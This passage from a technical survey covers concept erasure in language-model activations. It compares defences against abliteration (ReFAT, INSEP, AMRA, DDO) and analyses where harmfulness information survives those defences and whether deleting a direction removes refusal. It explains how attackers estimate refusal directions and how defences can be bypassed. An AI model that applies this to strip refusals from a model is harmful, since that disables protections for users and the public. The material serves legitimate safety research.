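In the earlier pair of coordinates, each coordinate has variance 1 in both classes, and the correlation is +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. The difference M has zeros on the diagonal and 1.6 off it, so its eigenvalues are +1.6 and −1.6. This makes p and q both 1, so erasure must remove one dimension. Along a direction (v₁, v₂), the class variances differ by 3.2v₁v₂, which is zero only if v₁ or v₂ is zero. Erasure can therefore keep the first coordinate or the second, but no other direction. If the classes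 are normal, the coordinate that is kept has the same distribution in both.

The label-free variant of QLEACE does not find this solution. After applying LEACE, it finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average and deletes the direction in which the difference is largest. The user can repeat this step any number of times. In the example, the first deletion removes one of the two diagonals. Along the other diagonal, the two classes still have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and distance from the centre still gives an AUC of 0.80. A second deletion removes this signal, but also everything else left in the representation.

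Deleting the directions where the class variances differ most can also leave the most informative directions in place, because the ratio of the variances determines how well the classes can be told apart. Variances of 12 and 10 differ by 2 but have a ratio of only 1.2, whereas variances of 0.09 and 0.01 differ by only 0.08 but have a ratio of 9.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead learns a projection by matching the densities of the classes. In principle, it could find the right projection in the two-dimensional example, because keeping only one coordinate makes the densities match. The paper still describes non-linear concept erasure as largely an open problem.

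A linear eraser must remove the most when one class has more variance in every direction. If harmful prompts have 10 per cent more variance in all 4,096 directions, then p is 4,096 and the only linear map that equalises the covariances is the one that sends everything to zero. A non-linear map can remove much less. If both classes were normal and each had equal variance in all directions, dividing each activation by its length would make their distributions identical and discard only the length. The bound therefore applies only to linear erasers.

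Exact linear erasure can appear to require removing even more dimensions when the covariances are estimated from samples. With 300 prompts per class in 4,096 dimensions, each sample covariance generally has rank 299, and their difference has 299 positive and 299 negative eigenvalues. Equalising the two sample covariances means removing 299 dimensions, and this does not guarantee that the covariances will match on new prompts. With many more prompts than dimensions, sampling error makes nearly every eigenvalue of the difference non-zero. Even if the true covariances were equal, about half the eigenvalues would be positive, and exact erasure on the sample would remove about 2,048 dimensions. A practical eraser has to ignore small differences, although many small differences can together provide a usable signal.

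### Why the number of erasure rounds is not a dimension

Researchers often estimate how many dimensions a model uses for a concept by erasing the concept repeatedly. They fit a linear classifier, delete its direction, fit another classifier to what remains, and count the rounds until no classifier beats chance. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this count can change when the same data is expressed in different coordinates.

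Their example has two independent normal variables, S and N, and the label is the sign of S. In the coordinates (S, N), the first round deletes S and leaves only N, which contains no information about the label, so the count is one.

Changing the coordinates to x₁ = S + N and x₂ = N loses no information, because S = x₁ − x₂. The first classifier finds the direction of x₁ − x₂, and deleting it leaves only a multiple of x₁ + x₂ = S + 2N. This still depends on S, and its sign matches the label 65 per cent of the time. The procedure therefore needs a second round, which makes the count two.

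The concept is no more complex than before, since one variable determines the label in both cases and deleting one well-chosen dimension hides the label. In the new coordinates, the means differ only in x₁, and deleting x₁ leaves N.

Jin and colleagues also found the effect in finite samples. The procedure stopped after one round in all 20 large-sample runs with the original coordinates, but took at least two rounds in all 20 with each of five mixtures of S and N. In a version with two outputs, the number of deleted dimensions rose from two to four, which was the whole space. They object to studies that treat a count of tens of directions as evidence that a model spreads a concept over that many dimensions, but not to using the count to describe a particular procedure.

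The numbers p and q in the bound above do not have this problem, because an invertible change of coordinates can change the eigenvalues of Σ_U − Σ_S but not how many are positive or negative. After whitening, p is the number of directions in which harmful prompts have more variance than harmless ones, and q is the number in which they have less.

### Second-order erasure in language models

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested a label-free covariance eraser on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their CovMatch step runs after LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. They took activations from the middle layer and erased one of three labels: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a biography, or whether a response was safe. They then trained a small neural network to recover the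 label. The table gives the network's average accuracy in per cent.

| Label | Always guessing the larger class | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 |

After LEACE, average accuracy on safety was still 22 points above the baseline. Deleting two more dimensions halved this gap and barely changed how well a probe could predict the helpfulness of the responses. This is some of the most direct evidence that safety information in language models can remain after a difference in means is removed, and that some of it lies in directions where the covariances differ.

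Individual models varied widely around these averages. In four models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on safety fell to the baseline after CovMatch. In Llama 3.2 3B it fell only from 83.7 to 82.1 per cent, and in Mistral 7B from 82.5 to 81.1. The remaining information in those two models might lie in higher moments, in directions of low variance, or in many weak differences.

Avitan and colleagues report that deleting three or more directions hid the labels no better than deleting fewer, and they regard the later directions as noise. But each model had only 7,200 training examples (about 3,600 per class). By the isotropic formula, a direction in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions can be detected only if its variance ratio exceeds about 2.1. These later directions may have been noise because the sample was too small to identify better ones.

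The small network was also an unreliable test. In Gemma 3 12B, its accuracy on gender was 53.9 per cent after LEACE and 60.6 per cent after CovMatch. CovMatch applies the same projection to every activation, so it cannot have added information. The network must have failed to detect information that was still present after LEACE. Some of the other results at the baseline may also reflect failed training rather than successful erasure.

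To remove what remains, the full MANCE method trains a non-linear probe and repeatedly nudges each activation to lower the probe's score, retraining the probe every eight rounds. It restricts the nudges to directions in which nearby unedited activations vary, on the theory that this does less damage to other information. When applied after LEACE and CovMatch, it reduced the average accuracy of predicting safety to 51.2 per cent, while the accuracy of predicting helpfulness fell by no more than 5 points in any model. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes from one kind of probe and does not prove that the label is unrecoverable.

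### Protection against one kernel does not carry over to others

Applying a linear eraser to a kernel's non-linear features seems to offer a way around the limits of linear erasure. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* with two competing optimisers. One fits a predictor of the label in the feature space, and the other finds a direction to delete so that the predictor fails. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce ordinary vectors whose features match the edited ones.

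They used the method to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. Before erasure, a predictor with any of the kernels they tried could tell male-biased from female-biased words with more than 99 per cent accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a predictor with the same kernel and settings averaged 59 per cent accuracy, but one with a polynomial kernel and different settings reached 98 per cent, and one with a Gaussian kernel reached 96 per cent. A small neural network reached 97 per cent whichever kernel they had used for erasure, and combining several kernels did not help.

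The edits did little damage to other information. In a test of one kernel on biographies represented by BERT, an older language model, accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell from 76.9 to 74.2 per cent. After the edits, the word vectors associated male and female names much less strongly with stereotyped fields, but linear erasure reduced this bias just as much. A label can remain easy to recover even when an edit has weakened its effect on some other measure.

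Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain why protection fails to carry over in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space stops only predictors that are linear in those features. A predictor that applies a further non-linear function to the features can still find the label. As with the original activations, the classes may have equal average features but differ in how the features vary.

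*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by approximating a Gaussian kernel with a finite list of features and deleting the directions in which the groups' averages of those features differ. A second-order version also deletes directions in which the features' covariances differ. The method needs labels to fit the eraser but not to apply it. Its broadest guarantee, which covers any later function of the erased features, depends on an affine model of the data.

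### The cost of guarding against non-linear predictors

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, aims to make the erased representation statistically independent of the label. It minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly non-linear functions of the representation vary with functions of the label. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the criterion is zero only if the representation and the label are independent, in which case no predictor could recover the label from the representation.

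Making a representation independent of the unwanted label in one step tends to destroy other information, so Obliviator does it gradually. In each round, it trains a small network, called an encoder, to transform the representation so that the output depends less on the unwanted label but stays informative about the original representation. If labels for a useful task are available, the encoder is also trained to preserve information about that task. A second step rearranges the output so that the useful information is easier to keep in the next round.

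After each round, Akbari and colleagues measured accuracy on the useful task and how accurately the best of several non-linear predictors could recover the unwanted label. The resulting curve shows how much task accuracy is lost as the label becomes harder to recover. They studied biographies, where the task was to predict profession and the unwanted label was gender, and tweets, where the task was to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user, and the unwanted label was race.

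Obliviator reduced the predictors to chance in all three tasks. On fine-tuned BERT representations, the best earlier method left accuracy on the unwanted label 12 to 14 points above chance. On representations without fine-tuning, the gap was 8 to 12 points. The cost of complete erasure depended on the circumstances:

- It was lower when the eraser could use task labels, because it then had a direct signal of what to keep.
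- It was lower for the newer Llama and DeepSeek models than for BERT. With task labels, DeepSeek representations lost only a little accuracy on professions.
- It was higher when the unwanted label and the task were more strongly associated in the sample, for example when 80 per cent of happy tweets but only 20 per cent of sad ones were in African-American English.

Akbari and colleagues concluded from the DeepSeek result that the trade-off between hiding gender and predicting profession comes partly from how a model represents them, not only from a real-world link between the two. In typical prompt collections, the harmful and harmless prompts are about different topics, so the effect of skewed samples suggests that erasing harmfulness would also remove a lot of other useful information.

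Each curve gives an upper limit on the damage that erasure must do, since a better eraser might do less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a better trade-off than Obliviator on the biographies, even though its method uses no task labels. The method trains an encoder to make its output independent of the unwanted label, and a decoder to rebuild the original representation from that output plus the label. If the decoder succeeds perfectly, the encoder has removed only the label.

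Under their theorem, perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together guarantee complete erasure with the least possible loss of information. Training on finite data may not achieve either. The guarantee also requires everything worth keeping to be independent of the label. Simai and colleagues note that otherwise no method can keep all the useful content and hide the label completely, because the content itself reveals the label. A prompt's topic is such content if it helps predict whether the prompt is harmful.

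Obliviator also looked less effective in tests by Avitan and colleagues, which allowed each eraser to reduce accuracy on a second label, such as profession, by at most 5 points. Within that limit, Obliviator did not reduce accuracy at predicting gender to chance in any of the 13 language models, while MANCE with both preliminary steps did so in 12. The two groups used different layers, models and probes, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

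Erasing a label inside a working language model also requires that later layers can use the edited activation. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, so it cannot always be put back into the model. KINDER outputs a new list of features, and later layers must be trained on it. LEACE, CovMatch and MANCE all return vectors of the original size.

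## How do defences hide the refusal direction, and what stays in the activations?

Defences against abliteration aim to keep an open-weight model refusing harmful requests even after an attacker has estimated a refusal direction and deleted it. They can't simply erase harmfulness from the model's activations, because the model's refusals depend on that information. Three designs from 2026, INSEP, AMRA and DDO, interfere with the attacker's estimate. An older design, ReFAT, instead trains the model to refuse without the direction.

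### ReFAT: refusing without the direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, designed ReFAT mainly to protect models against jailbreak prompts. They had found that successful jailbreaks shift a harmful prompt's activation towards the harmless ones, in roughly the opposite direction to the difference in means. Deleting the refusal direction during training imitates such attacks and takes little compute.

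ReFAT fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. It deletes the refusal direction from the activations on a random share of the harmful examples, so the model can lower its loss on them only by using other information to refuse. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs without this deletion.

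ReFAT's loss does not penalise a gap between the class means, so harmful and harmless activations can stay as far apart as before, and an attacker can still estimate a direction that separates them. Brugere and colleagues object that ReFAT's protection is tied to the directions deleted in training, while an attacker can estimate a new one from other prompts, another layer or another token position.

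### INSEP: bringing the means together

INSEP trains the model to reduce the gap between harmful and harmless prompts directly, by lowering the separability ratio d (defined in the first section) at each layer. This ratio is the squared gap between the two means along the difference-in-means direction r̂, divided by the sum of the two variances along r̂.

The model can lower this ratio by moving the means closer together or by spreading the activations out along r̂. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

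Each training step begins with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. INSEP whitens their activations and finds the direction along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless mean relative to their spread. It then focuses training on the 64 prompts per class that are easiest to separate along that direction, recomputing r̂ from them and adjusting the model to lower d.

A model could also lower d by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and its refusals with it. The full loss includes three terms to prevent this:

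L = λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

Here d₀ is the separability before training, and the λs are weights. Each behavioural term is small when the model gives a high probability to the desired replies:

- R covers the original model's own refusals of harmful prompts.
- C covers its own answers to harmless prompts.
- P covers refusals of harmful prompts when the reply already begins with agreement, such as "Sure, here is".

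Brugere and colleagues leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so that INSEP does not reinforce that model's mistakes. They freeze the original weights and train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights.

The term for harmless prompts was essential. Removing it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced the share of coherent replies from 1.000 to an average of 0.587. Such a model may give few harmful answers, but only because it gives few useful answers of any kind.

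### AMRA: moving the signal elsewhere

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits a model's weights without fine-tuning it. Each layer has two matrices that write to the residual stream. For each matrix that AMRA edits, Truong finds one or more directions that capture much of the difference between its outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. AMRA then replaces each direction r with a random vector a, called an alias. With a single direction, the edited matrix is

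W′ = W + (a − r)rᵀW

If the original matrix would produce 3r + v, where v is at right angles to r, the edited matrix produces 3a + v. The alias a is chosen at random but then fixed, so it is the same for every prompt.

Later layers do not respond to the alias as they did to r, so the edit alone would disrupt refusal. AMRA therefore also corrects the matrices that take the residual stream as input. Truong runs prompts through the original and edited models, compares the activations that reach each of these matrices, and computes a low-rank correction that brings the matrix's output as close as possible to the original.

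This repair worked better in Llama 3 8B than in Gemma 2 9B, the two models Truong tested. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 70.2 to 68.8 per cent in Llama, but from 56.2 to 33.6 per cent in Gemma. Truong attributes the larger loss to the Gemma edit, which replaced four directions per matrix instead of one.

AMRA's edit moves the refusal signal without destroying it. The map that turns r into a is invertible unless a is exactly perpendicular to r, which almost never happens when a is random. An invertible linear map leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so at the output of the edited matrix the classes are as far apart after whitening as they were before the edit.

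The edit can still make the gap smaller in the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of many matrices. In Llama, AMRA edits layers 9 to 31, which contain 46 such matrices. Suppose each matrix contributes a gap of 1 between the class means before the edit, always in the same direction, for a total of 46. Truong draws each entry of an alias from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.025, so in 4,096 dimensions an alias has a length of about 1.6. If every matrix has its own alias, the 46 aliases are nearly perpendicular, and the total gap is about 1.6 × √46 = 11.

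The repair gives us reason to expect that a linear classifier would still work, because each correction amounts to a linear map from the edited activations to an approximation of the original ones. If the approximation is good, we can separate the edited activations by applying this map and then a linear classifier that separated the originals, and the combination is still linear. Truong names non-linear probes and iterative searches as possible ways around AMRA that the experiments did not cover.

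### DDO: adding a larger signal

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) makes the difference in means larger but points it in a harmless direction. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, take over a few little-used neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks. Each neuron measures a, the position of its input along the refusal direction, and adds a multiple of a decoy vector u to the residual stream. The vector u is at right angles to the refusal direction. Apart from a constant factor, the multiple is

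g(a) = βa² / (1 + e^(−βa))

With β = 1.3, the value for Llama 3 8B, g is 0 at a = 0, about 1.0 at a = 1 and 4.8 at a = 2, but only 0.4 at a = −2. Prompts far along the refusal direction therefore get a large push along u, and other prompts get little or none.

Muhamed and colleagues optimise the decoy vectors on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and leave the model's other weights unchanged. Their loss has four parts. The first rewards refusals of harmful prompts, and the second keeps outputs on harmless prompts close to the original model's. The third simulates an attack by re-estimating the difference in means and deleting it, then penalises any change in the model's output. The fourth favours replies whose first word signals a refusal. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

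A short argument shows why a strong decoy misleads the estimate. Let s be the length of the decoy's contribution to the difference in means, ρ the length of everything else in it, and ρ_R the length of the part along the refusal direction. By the triangle inequality, the whole difference has a length of at least s − ρ. As the decoy adds nothing along the refusal direction, the cosine between the estimated direction and the refusal direction is at most

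ρ_R / (s − ρ)

If the decoy contributes 10, the rest 2 and the refusal part 1, the cosine is at most 0.125. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general version for attackers who delete several directions at once. In the middle of the edited layers in Qwen, Mistral and Yi models, they measured cosines between −0.05 and 0.05, so an attacker who deletes the estimated direction there removes almost none of the original one.

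A decoy that pushes all harmful prompts the same way can mislead an attacker who estimates one direction, but it offers less protection against one who estimates several. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tested groups of neurons that each respond to a slightly different direction. In Llama, the strongest decoy component was 934 times as large as the second strongest with one neuron per layer, but only 15 times as large with four varied neurons. Each component is weaker in this design, because a total strength of B spread over k components leaves the weakest with at most B/√k.

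The position of the decoys also matters. Without any attack, placing them in the layers where refusal forms cut Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 93 to 68 per cent, while placing them earlier left it at 93 per cent.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried to hide the refusal direction with linear edits, such as rotating it. These edits failed once an attacker re-estimated the difference in means, because the difference had rotated too. After a rotation, the attack succeeded on 68 per cent of harmful prompts. AMRA's edits to individual matrices are also linear, but they differ from layer to layer, so this result may not apply to AMRA.

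DDO should make harmful prompts easier for a monitor to detect, because it adds a second large gap between the class means. It probably also changes the covariance. The push grows roughly with the square of a, so harmful prompts with different values of a end up at different distances along u, while harmless prompts stay close together. The harmful prompts should therefore be more spread out along u.

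### Why the information must remain

All these defences are meant to preserve refusal, which limits how much they can hide. Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 2 per cent of harmless ones. We can classify prompts by taking the full set of activations that feed this decision, running the rest of the model on them and checking whether it refuses. This method is right 98 per cent of the time, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The best possible classifier of the same activations must be at least as accurate.

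The argument still holds if the model picks its words partly at random, because the random choices add no information about the prompt. A defence can only change how hard the information is to extract. In an open-weight model, there is a limit to how hard it can be, because the remaining layers already extract the information and anyone can download them.

The argument does not establish whether the information lies in the means, the covariances or something else. If both classes were normal with equal means, all of it would lie in the covariances. Eight independent directions in which one class has nine times the variance of the other would be enough, since the best classification rule would then misclassify 1.8 per cent of prompts.

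The 98 per cent bound also does not apply to a single layer and token position. When a model computes the first word of its reply, later layers can use the activations at every position in the prompt. The last token's activation at a middle layer might contain no sign of harm if a later layer copies that information from an earlier token.

Two positions can even carry the information together when neither carries any alone, as with the earlier pair of hidden variables that were equal in one class and opposite in the other.

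The decision to refuse may also come after the first word of the reply. Without the fourth part of its loss, DDO could produce models that began with "Sure" and switched to a refusal mid-sentence. In such a model, the activation that determines the first word does not necessarily show whether a refusal will follow.

If the first word does show whether the reply is a refusal, the bound applies to the last token's activation at the final layer, because the model's last step is linear apart from a rescaling that doesn't change which word scores highest. If every refusal began with "I" and every other reply with "Sure", the difference between those two words' scores would be a linear classifier with 98 per cent accuracy. A defence could then make the classes hard to separate linearly in earlier layers, but not in the last one.

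A model's activations reveal at least as much as its behaviour does, and can reveal more. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) scored prompts by the angles of their activations in six models, including two that could no longer refuse because they had been abliterated. In all six, the score perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with aggressive wording (an AUC of 1.000). The test may have been easy, though, since Schwarz's probes also did much better on such prompts than on matched pairs.

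### What INSEP leaves at one layer

The argument does not settle whether a defence can hide the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the one layer and position an attacker examines. Brugere and colleagues tested this at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B, at the last token of the prompt. They estimated directions from 864 prompts per class and scored other prompts from the same collections.

INSEP reduced the squared distance between the class means from 5.06 to 0.05. The AUC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. But a whitened linear classifier, a form of LDA, still had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 1.000 before the defence.

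The next table gives AUCs for the original model and the range over three further training runs of INSEP.

| Score | Original model | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.000 | 0.533 to 0.594 |
| Whitened linear classifier | 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Radial kernel | 1.000 | 0.949 to 0.965 |
| Radial kernel after whitening | 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Length of the activation | 0.506 | 0.508 to 0.541 |

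The radial kernel did slightly worse without whitening, probably because high-variance directions dominate the distances it uses, while much of the remaining signal lies in low-variance directions. A linear classifier separated the classes just as well, so the kernel's success is not evidence of a difference in covariance.

Activation length barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. In an earlier example, harmful prompts had 10 per cent more variance in every direction, and length alone separated the classes well. Such a uniform difference is therefore unlikely here, but the length results provide little evidence about differences in individual directions, especially those with low variance.

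INSEP also hides the signal less well on unfamiliar prompts. When Brugere and colleagues estimated the difference in means from a separate collection of harmful questions, its AUC rose to 0.65.

### Longer training

INSEP normally trains for 150 steps. Brugere and colleagues continued four runs to 900 steps to check whether more training would remove the remaining signal. The table gives averages at the same layer. The gap and the spread (the standard deviation within a class) are measured along the difference in means.

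| Steps | Gap | Spread | AUC, difference in means | Mahalanobis distance | AUC, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.39 | 0.999 | 18.63 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.912 | 10.71 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.794 | 7.99 | 1.000 |
| 150 | 0.09 | 1.33 | 0.584 | 4.67 | 0.998 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.568 | 3.77 | 0.993 |
| 600 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.567 | 3.37 | 0.997 |
| 900 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.520 | 2.68 | 0.996 |

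By step 150, INSEP had lowered its separability ratio both by shrinking the gap about 24-fold and by increasing the spread 3.4-fold.

The Mahalanobis distance fell much more slowly, from 18.63 to 4.67 by step 150 and 2.68 by step 900. This fall is a side effect, since INSEP does not train on the distance directly. LDA separated new prompts almost perfectly, which is better evidence that the classes still differ than the remaining distance is, because sampling error alone would keep an estimated distance above zero.

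At step 900, LDA scored an AUC of 0.996, higher than the 0.971 that a distance of 2.68 would give if both classes were normal with the same covariance. The covariances may be unequal, but the gap could also come from non-normal activations or from regularising the covariance estimate.

Some of what LDA detects may be unrelated to refusal. Brugere and colleagues found that the whitened direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts at the first layer of the original model, before any processing related to refusal, and concluded that it tracks the content of the prompts. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, so harmful and harmless requests on the same topics would be a harder test.

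### Close means, but not equal ones

In INSEP's results, the means after the defence are close in ordinary distance but far apart relative to the spread in some directions. The results therefore do not show what happens when only the covariances differ.

A squared gap of 0.05 puts the class means 0.22 apart. For the Mahalanobis distance to be 4.67, the standard deviation within a class must be at most 0.22/4.67, or about 0.05, in at least one direction, compared with 1.33 along the difference in means. These numbers are close to those in the earlier example, where the means differed by 0.2 on an axis with a standard deviation of 0.04 and LDA made almost no mistakes.

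INSEP therefore nearly meets the weakest of the three conditions in the first section, that the means agree along one estimated direction. It does not make the means equal in every direction. Neither AMRA nor DDO is designed to do that, and DDO is designed to increase the difference between the means.

No published study appears to have equalised the means exactly in a model defended against abliteration, or run QDA on one. Brugere and colleagues did neither. The closest evidence comes from Avitan and colleagues, who could predict safety in ordinary models after applying LEACE.

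Even along the difference in means, it is unclear whether INSEP leaves a difference in variance between harmful and harmless prompts. Brugere and colleagues report only the spread of the two classes combined, which was 1.33 at step 150. If both classes widened equally, distance from the centre would not distinguish them. But if the harmless prompts kept their original standard deviation of 0.39, that of the harmful prompts must have risen to about 1.84. If both classes were also normally distributed around the same centre, distance from it would have an AUC of 0.87, while the usual score along the same direction is close to chance.

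## If the classes can be told apart, can the refusal be removed?

Being able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones is not enough to remove a model's refusals. The most direct test so far used a small Llama model defended with INSEP. The model still refused almost everything it should after the deletion of a direction that separated the classes almost perfectly. Harmful and harmless prompts can also still be told apart from a model's activations after its refusals have been removed. But the INSEP test was narrow, and a result on undefended models suggests that covariance can help an attacker.

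### Predicting, deciding and editing

A feature predicts the class if its value tends to differ between harmful and harmless prompts. It affects refusal if changing it alone changes whether the model refuses. An edit removes refusal cleanly if the edited model answers harmful prompts and keeps its other abilities. A feature can predict the class without affecting refusal, and an edit that changes whether the model refuses can still damage its other abilities.

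Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Harmless prompts have a mean of 0 in both, while harmful prompts have a mean of 4 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂. In both classes, the standard deviation is 1 in x₁ and 0.05 in x₂. The model refuses whenever x₁ is above 2, regardless of x₂, so it refuses 97.7 per cent of harmful prompts and 2.3 per cent of harmless ones.

The coordinate x₂ predicts whether a prompt is harmful better than x₁ does, but it plays no part in the decision to refuse. The class means are ten standard deviations apart in x₂ and only four in x₁, so LDA gives x₂ 50 times the weight of x₁. Deleting the LDA direction from every activation leaves the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 97.7 per cent. Deleting the difference-in-means direction, which points mostly along x₁ and is a slightly worse detector, reduces the rate to zero.

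Real prompt collections contain predictors like x₂. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that harmful requests in AdvBench all end with a punctuation mark, while Alpaca's harmless instructions almost never do. A classifier that used only this feature had an AUC above 0.99. Yet adding a full stop to a harmless request is unlikely to make a model refuse it.

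*Parasite Features* (2026) calls a direction discriminative if it distinguishes inputs and steering if it changes outputs. Sometimes one direction does both. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Gemma 2 2B, which normally wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. The direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it to the activations removed the markers every time, while the JSON remained valid and the answers correct.

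The same model behaved differently when asked about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, its activations separated invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000. But adding the difference in means made the model fabricate more answers. Another direction that detected invented names was about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model decline to answer.

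Galeone and colleagues caution that such an angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be controlled. Their two detectors of invented names were both nearly perfect, but their directions were about 83 degrees apart. In thousands of dimensions, many nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same two classes, so finding one is weak evidence that the model uses it.

A statistically significant probe result also doesn't guarantee that deleting the direction will change behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions meant to predict when a model gives in and changes its answer. Deleting directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the one scoring 0.632 carried statistically significant information about the label. Deleting one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers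 by 4.8 percentage points.

Even an edit that removes refusals may have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examined 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that deleting the refusal direction also changed how models from several families made decisions unrelated to refusal.

### Why the best detector can be a poor place to edit

As earlier examples showed, LDA gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary. It may also cancel noise by using coordinates that carry no information about the class. In the example from Jin and colleagues, the best classifier subtracted x₂ from x₁ to remove noise, although the class means differed only in x₁.

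*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) distinguishes between the filter used to read a concept and the pattern of change in activations when the concept is present. The LDA direction is the filter, and the difference in means is the pattern. Multiplying the LDA direction by the covariance matrix gives the difference in means, up to a scale factor.

According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the two directions coincide only if the difference in means is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance. Otherwise, the more uneven the within-class variance, the larger the angle between them can be. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) proved that the cosine of this angle can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest within-class variance to the smallest.

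In the two-coordinate example, κ is 400, which allows an angle of up to 84 degrees, and the actual angle is 82 degrees. In the model defended with INSEP, the spreads in the previous section imply that κ is at least about 700, so the whitened direction could be almost perpendicular to the difference in means.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best detectors were near the whitened end, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. They also added the directions to the activations, at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best detector of truthfulness shifted the models towards true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did.

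The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and some intermediate directions steered 27 to 56 per cent better. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. They added a direction or rotated towards it instead of deleting it, and they did not test refusal, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about abliteration.

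Editing along a direction can also have little effect because later layers barely respond to it. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the outputs of four models respond to small changes in their activations. The typical response was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the space, and these directions changed with the prompt. Outputs were 26 per cent more sensitive to changes along difference-in-means directions than along linear-probe directions.

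When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent and detection accuracy fell by only 3 per cent. A direction can therefore be good for both detection and steering, but training it only to detect does not ensure that it steers well. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats the two purposes separately, using the difference in means to trace causes and whitening only to measure accuracy.

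### Deleting the whitened direction

Brugere and colleagues compared the two directions in Llama 3.2 1B, with and without INSEP. They matched the two edits on prompts, layer and strength, and reported each at the strongest setting that kept the model's replies coherent. They measured the harm score, a classifier's rating from 0 to 1 of how far the model complied with forbidden requests.

| Model | Direction deleted | AUC along the direction | Harm score after deletion |
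|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

The undefended model's harm score was 0.08 before any edit. The whitened direction separated the classes slightly better than the difference in means, but deleting it was less effective at removing refusal. In the defended model, harm stayed low after deleting either direction, and the two scores differed by an amount within the variation across three training runs. Deleting a difference in means estimated from a separate collection of harmful questions gave a harm score of 0.033 in the defended model and 0.489 in the undefended model.

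Brugere and colleagues' explanation that the whitened direction tracks the content of prompts, not refusal, is plausible. They read activations at the last token, which belongs to the fixed text that follows every user's request. The whitened direction already separates the classes in the first layer, where this token has received information from the rest of the prompt through only one round of attention, so the separation probably reflects which words the prompt contains.

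On the undefended model, however, deleting the whitened direction raised the harm score from 0.08 to 0.395, which should not have happened if the direction tracked only content that had no bearing on refusal. The cosine between the whitened direction and the difference in means is always positive, so deleting the first also removes part of the second, which may explain the rise. Alternatively, some of the content that the whitened direction tracks may affect whether the model refuses.

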